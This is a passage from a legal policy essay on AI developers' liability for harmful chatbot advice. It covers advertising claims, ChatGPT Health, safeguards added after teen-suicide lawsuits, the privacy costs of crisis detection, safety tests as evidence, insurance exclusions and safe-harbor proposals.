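A developer can also lower its risk of liability without changing the assistant's answers. It can test its advertising claims before publishing them, move health or legal questions into a separate product, or monitor conversations for signs of danger. Each of these steps creates records that a plaintiff may later show to a jury.

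### Evidence before advertising

Mara's company could have tested its physician comparison before publishing it, as the FTC's order now requires of DoNotPay. The test would have to be large enough to support the claim. If the assistant answered 92% of 200 health questions correctly and physicians answered 90% of a similar set correctly, the margin of error on that two-point lead would be nearly six points either way, so the assistant might be worse. With 5,000 questions in each set, the margin would fall to about one point, and the same lead would support the advertisement.

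A test also stops supporting a claim once the developer replaces the tested model. A careful company would keep a file for each factual claim, recording the model version, the test questions, the comparison group and a date for retesting.

The company could choose vague praise instead, since a court would probably treat it as puffery. But a plaintiff can use a slogan to show that the company expected health questions or undercut its own warning. State officials have also sued over broad assurances of safety. Texas named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant in its October suit, according to Law360. Florida also named him in its June suit, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. These suits give executives a personal reason to check what they say at a product launch.

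An advertisement is safer if it makes a limited claim that has been tested and is true. For example, it could state that the assistant matched a pharmacists' reference on 97% of 2,000 questions about pairs of common medicines. One wrong answer would not breach that promise, and readers would learn that about 3% of the answers were wrong. Companies with good results gain from publishing them, but those with poor results will still prefer a slogan.

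OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) comes fairly close to the limited kind of claim. It calls GPT-5.6 Sol "our strongest model yet for health" and compares the GPT-5.6 models with GPT-5.5 on a published test rather than with doctors.

### ChatGPT Health as a separate product

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT with its own files and memories, where users could connect their medical records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes tests based on criteria that physicians wrote, and states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI began with a small group of users and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

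A developer has more control over a separate product. It can test a narrower range of questions, require users to list their medicines, show a specific warning at the right moment and delay the launch in countries with stricter laws. A legal version could ask which court is handling a case before it calculates a deadline, and give no deadline if it lacks a current rule.

A developer that sells a product named Health can no longer argue that it sold only a general tool. The name gives the product an obvious ordinary purpose, which helps a user who claims an implied warranty or has to show that her use was foreseeable. In Outer Temple Chambers' *The ChatBot will see you now*, the English barrister Harry Lambert doubts that a generic disclaimer would defeat a negligence claim over a wrong diagnosis. He compares the developer to a surveyor who certifies that a building is sound and then tells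 the buyer to check the foundations herself. Lambert represents bereaved parents in other technology cases, but his comparison is fair when the user can't check the answer. It is weaker when she easily could, for example by calling a pharmacist.

Access to a user's medical records further weakens the developer's position. If Mara's medication list contained the first medicine when she asked about the second, her case would resemble *Happel v. Wal-Mart*, in which the pharmacy had the customer's allergies on file. The developer would have the facts it needed to check the two medicines against a database.

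OpenAI found that more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access took place outside the dedicated space. When it opened Health to American adults on July 23, it ended the separation by letting ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. This is more convenient and may prevent errors when someone mentions a symptom while planning a trip. It also means that a developer can't confine its duties to the dedicated space, since most health conversations happen outside it.

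The change also affected privacy. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected health data. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*.

### What companies changed after the lawsuits

When Sewell Setzer's family sued Character Technologies in October 2024, the company announced measures the same day to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On October 29, 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then it limited them to two hours a day. The ban affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users,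 according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued. In it, the company promised parental controls and admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said it would send some conversations that showed acute distress to models that spend longer reasoning. OpenAI launched the parental controls on September 29, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025). Parents can set hours when a child can't use ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

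On May 7, 2026, OpenAI extended its self-harm alerts to cover adult users. A user can name a trusted contact, and trained reviewers decide whether to notify that person of a serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI aims to review each case within an hour, and the alert contains no transcript (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

A week later OpenAI described temporary "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it reported that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how often the responses are now safe. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or one from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most responses unsafe.

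The lawsuits probably sped up some of these changes, but the dates alone don't show that they caused them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the work was already underway and that it had begun building family features earlier that year. The company has an interest in saying so, but engineers rarely build a system of linked accounts in five weeks. Character Technologies is also unlikely to have designed its October 2024 measures on the day it announced them.

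Other pressures built up at the same time. California's attorney general raised children's safety with Altman in person, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess chatbots' effects on children. In October California enacted a law requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. Character Technologies cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its ban.

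Internal documents or a comparison with similar companies that faced no lawsuits would be better evidence. If those companies improved their safeguards just as quickly, the lawsuits mattered less than one would infer from the dates.

### The privacy cost of safeguards

Most of these safeguards require the company to learn more about its users. To find out who is a minor, it has to ask for identification or estimate age from behavior. OpenAI estimates age, and it acknowledges on its help page that ChatGPT may apply teen protections to an adult. To correct the mistake, the adult may have to provide more personal information.

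Crisis detection is harder because most users are not in crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would correctly flag 1,485 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so about 87% of its flags would be false alarms.

If the company alerted families automatically, it would frighten thousands of them for no reason and expose private conversations about grief or fiction. Human review prevents many of those false alarms, but it lets strangers read the conversations. Trusted Contact reduces the intrusion on privacy because adults choose to join.

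OpenAI's reviewers gave its safety summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves some room for false notes about a person's state of mind. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, which protects privacy but could also remove evidence a family would later want.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats to others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes account bans and appeals. A developer that feared only lawsuits would probably report more people, because the victims of a missed threat have larger claims than someone the police visit by mistake.

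### When a test becomes evidence

A safety test can protect users and also prove that the company knew of a danger. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave compliant answers in 91% of OpenAI's test conversations about suicide, up from 77%. The family of someone who died the following month could cite the remaining 9% as a known risk. OpenAI would answer that the test cases were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was much lower.

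The law mostly does not protect a company that avoids testing to limit its liability. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field and required it to test its products. California's rule on warnings likewise covers risks that a company could have known about. The table shows what a developer might expect if a user is later injured.

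| What the developer did | Negligence or warning claim | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Found the risk and largely fixed it | Weaker | Very unlikely |
| Found the risk and did nothing | Strong | Possible |
| Skipped a test that would have revealed the risk | Strong | Less likely, unless it avoided the test on purpose |
| Could not have found the risk with any reasonable test | Weak | Very unlikely |

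Testing therefore benefits a developer that is willing to act on the results. But a developer that expects to do nothing about them gains a small legal advantage by not testing, because a plaintiff will find it harder to prove that a test would have revealed the risk than to produce a report showing that one did.

Keeping test results secret offers a developer limited protection, since plaintiffs can obtain them in discovery and employees may come forward. Bernard and Hendrix note that whistleblowers' accounts help support the eight states' claim that OpenAI should have known of its products' dangers. Florida alleges that the company suppressed internal warnings. A developer can have its lawyers direct some tests, but privilege protects communications with the lawyers, not the underlying facts.

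Medicine partly solves this problem with a 2005 federal statute. Under it, hospitals can send error reports to patient safety organizations, and courts generally can't use those reports in malpractice suits. Patients can still get their medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect the failure reports that developers share while leaving transcripts and the model itself open to plaintiffs.

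### Later repairs

Developers also worry that a jury will treat a new safeguard as an admission that the old product was defective. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from using a later improvement to prove a defect, carelessness or the need for a warning, though they can use one to contradict a witness.

California applies a similar rule to negligence but not to strict liability, because of *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A man blamed his crash on an aluminum gearbox, and the maker had later switched to a stronger metal. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a danger in place and risk many more lawsuits just to keep an improvement out of evidence.

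The Raines could therefore use the parental controls introduced in September 2025 to support their design claim, but not to prove negligence. A judge would have to tell jurors to consider the controls for the first claim and ignore them for the second, an instruction that is hard to follow. In the federal suits over the Florida State University shooting, Rule 407 would bar plaintiffs from using later safeguards to prove either kind of claim.

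Whether the controls count as a later repair depends on when the user died. Adam Raine died before OpenAI introduced them, but Mathias Habib died more than six months after, so they are not a later repair in his family's case. OpenAI can cite them there as a precaution, and the family can argue that they were inadequate.

Some courts also admit evidence from a company's investigation after an accident, reasoning that studying a problem is not the same as fixing it. If a developer retests its model after a death, a jury may therefore see the results.

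### What insurers exclude

A commercial general liability policy pays a company's legal defense and damages when someone claims a bodily injury. Such policies usually covered AI simply because they did not mention it, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and defamation and similar harms, which insurers call personal and advertising injury. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies for products and completed work. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the wording applies to any machine-learning system that can create content or responses,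 so it includes general-purpose assistants.

A review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026 (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Those records show which exclusions insurers may use, but not how many customers have lost coverage. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that licensed insurers offered no regulated replacement coverage.

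The exclusions may hurt deployers more than large developers. The company behind Mara's health app could lose its coverage for her injury and have to pay its own lawyers. Testudo, a specialist insurer, planned to cover injuries from reliance on AI output, but not for developers or companies that customize a model to build their own application. Developers often have separate insurance for professional errors, but Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley wrote for those policies too.

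Insurers fear a single flaw that injures many people at once. Suppose 100,000 people ask about Mara's two medicines and 3% receive the false answer. If 30 of those 3,000 people each suffer a $300,000 loss, the insurer faces $9 million in claims. Car insurers can spread risk across drivers because their crashes rarely share a cause, but an AI insurer can't assume that errors are independent.

An insurer that covers AI risks instead of excluding them can influence safeguards by setting conditions. Boiler insurers have long inspected boilers, and many cyber insurers require extra login security. An AI insurer could charge a deployer less for checking drug questions against a database, rerunning a fixed set of dangerous questions after every model update, and having a person review serious complaints. It would need data on which precautions reduce claims, and that data is still scarce.

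### The case for and against relying on liability

Liability is attractive because the developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. A court can make the developer pay for injuries and let it find the cheapest way to prevent them, without prescribing a database check in advance. Liability also compensates the injured person, which a fine paid to the state does not.

The process is slow, though. The Raines sued in August 2025 and had not reached trial by December 2026, and developers replace models much faster. It is also expensive. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, estimated that each dollar an injured person receives costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. The paper argued that customers and regulators already push the makers of widely sold products toward safety, so liability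 adds less than people assume.

That argument is weaker for AI advice. Customers can't easily reward the more accurate assistant if they can't tell which answers are wrong, and no American agency approves general-purpose assistants before release. But verdicts may also be a poor guide for developers. One jury could award a family millions and another could reject a nearly identical claim, leaving it unclear which safeguard would have been enough.

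In an earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that the threat of a lawsuit fails to deter when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes or when the people it injures are unlikely to sue. The first problem arises with a small health app that has no insurance, and the second with a user who never learns that a vague answer delayed her diagnosis. Both problems are reasons to add direct requirements, such as minimum testing or compulsory insurance, even if lawsuits deter large developers reasonably well.

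### Safe harbors for meeting a standard

A **safe harbor** protects a company from some liability if it meets conditions set in advance. The most developed proposal is Ball's (2025) *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under it, government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Consumer-protection law would still apply.

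Developers would know in advance what they had to do, and private certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature could. Ball wants several certifiers to compete. Developers might then choose the most lenient one, so he proposes safeguards and would have government oversee the certifiers.

Whether the safe harbor applied to Mara would depend on the meaning of "misuse". If it meant any breach of the company's usage policy, a ban on tailored medical advice could defeat her tort claims. The safe harbor would not apply if "misuse" meant a use the company neither invited nor should have expected, because the company advertised its answers to health questions.

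Courts usually treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence of a sound design, not as a complete defense. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), however, the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over medical devices that federal regulators had reviewed in detail and approved. A certificate about a developer's general safety practices would offer much less assurance than that review, since the certifier might never have tested the assistant on drug interactions.

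Texas has enacted a narrower protection. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, shields a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. This protection covers only violations of that law, which the attorney general enforces, so it would not affect a private injury claim. The federal RISE Act would give immunity only to developers that publish information about how their models work and where they fail.

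A legislature could apply the Texas idea to tort claims by barring punitive damages based on a developer's own test results if the developer had promptly reported the problem and begun to fix it. Mara would still recover $225,000 for her injury, and the company would have less reason to avoid the test that might have prevented it.
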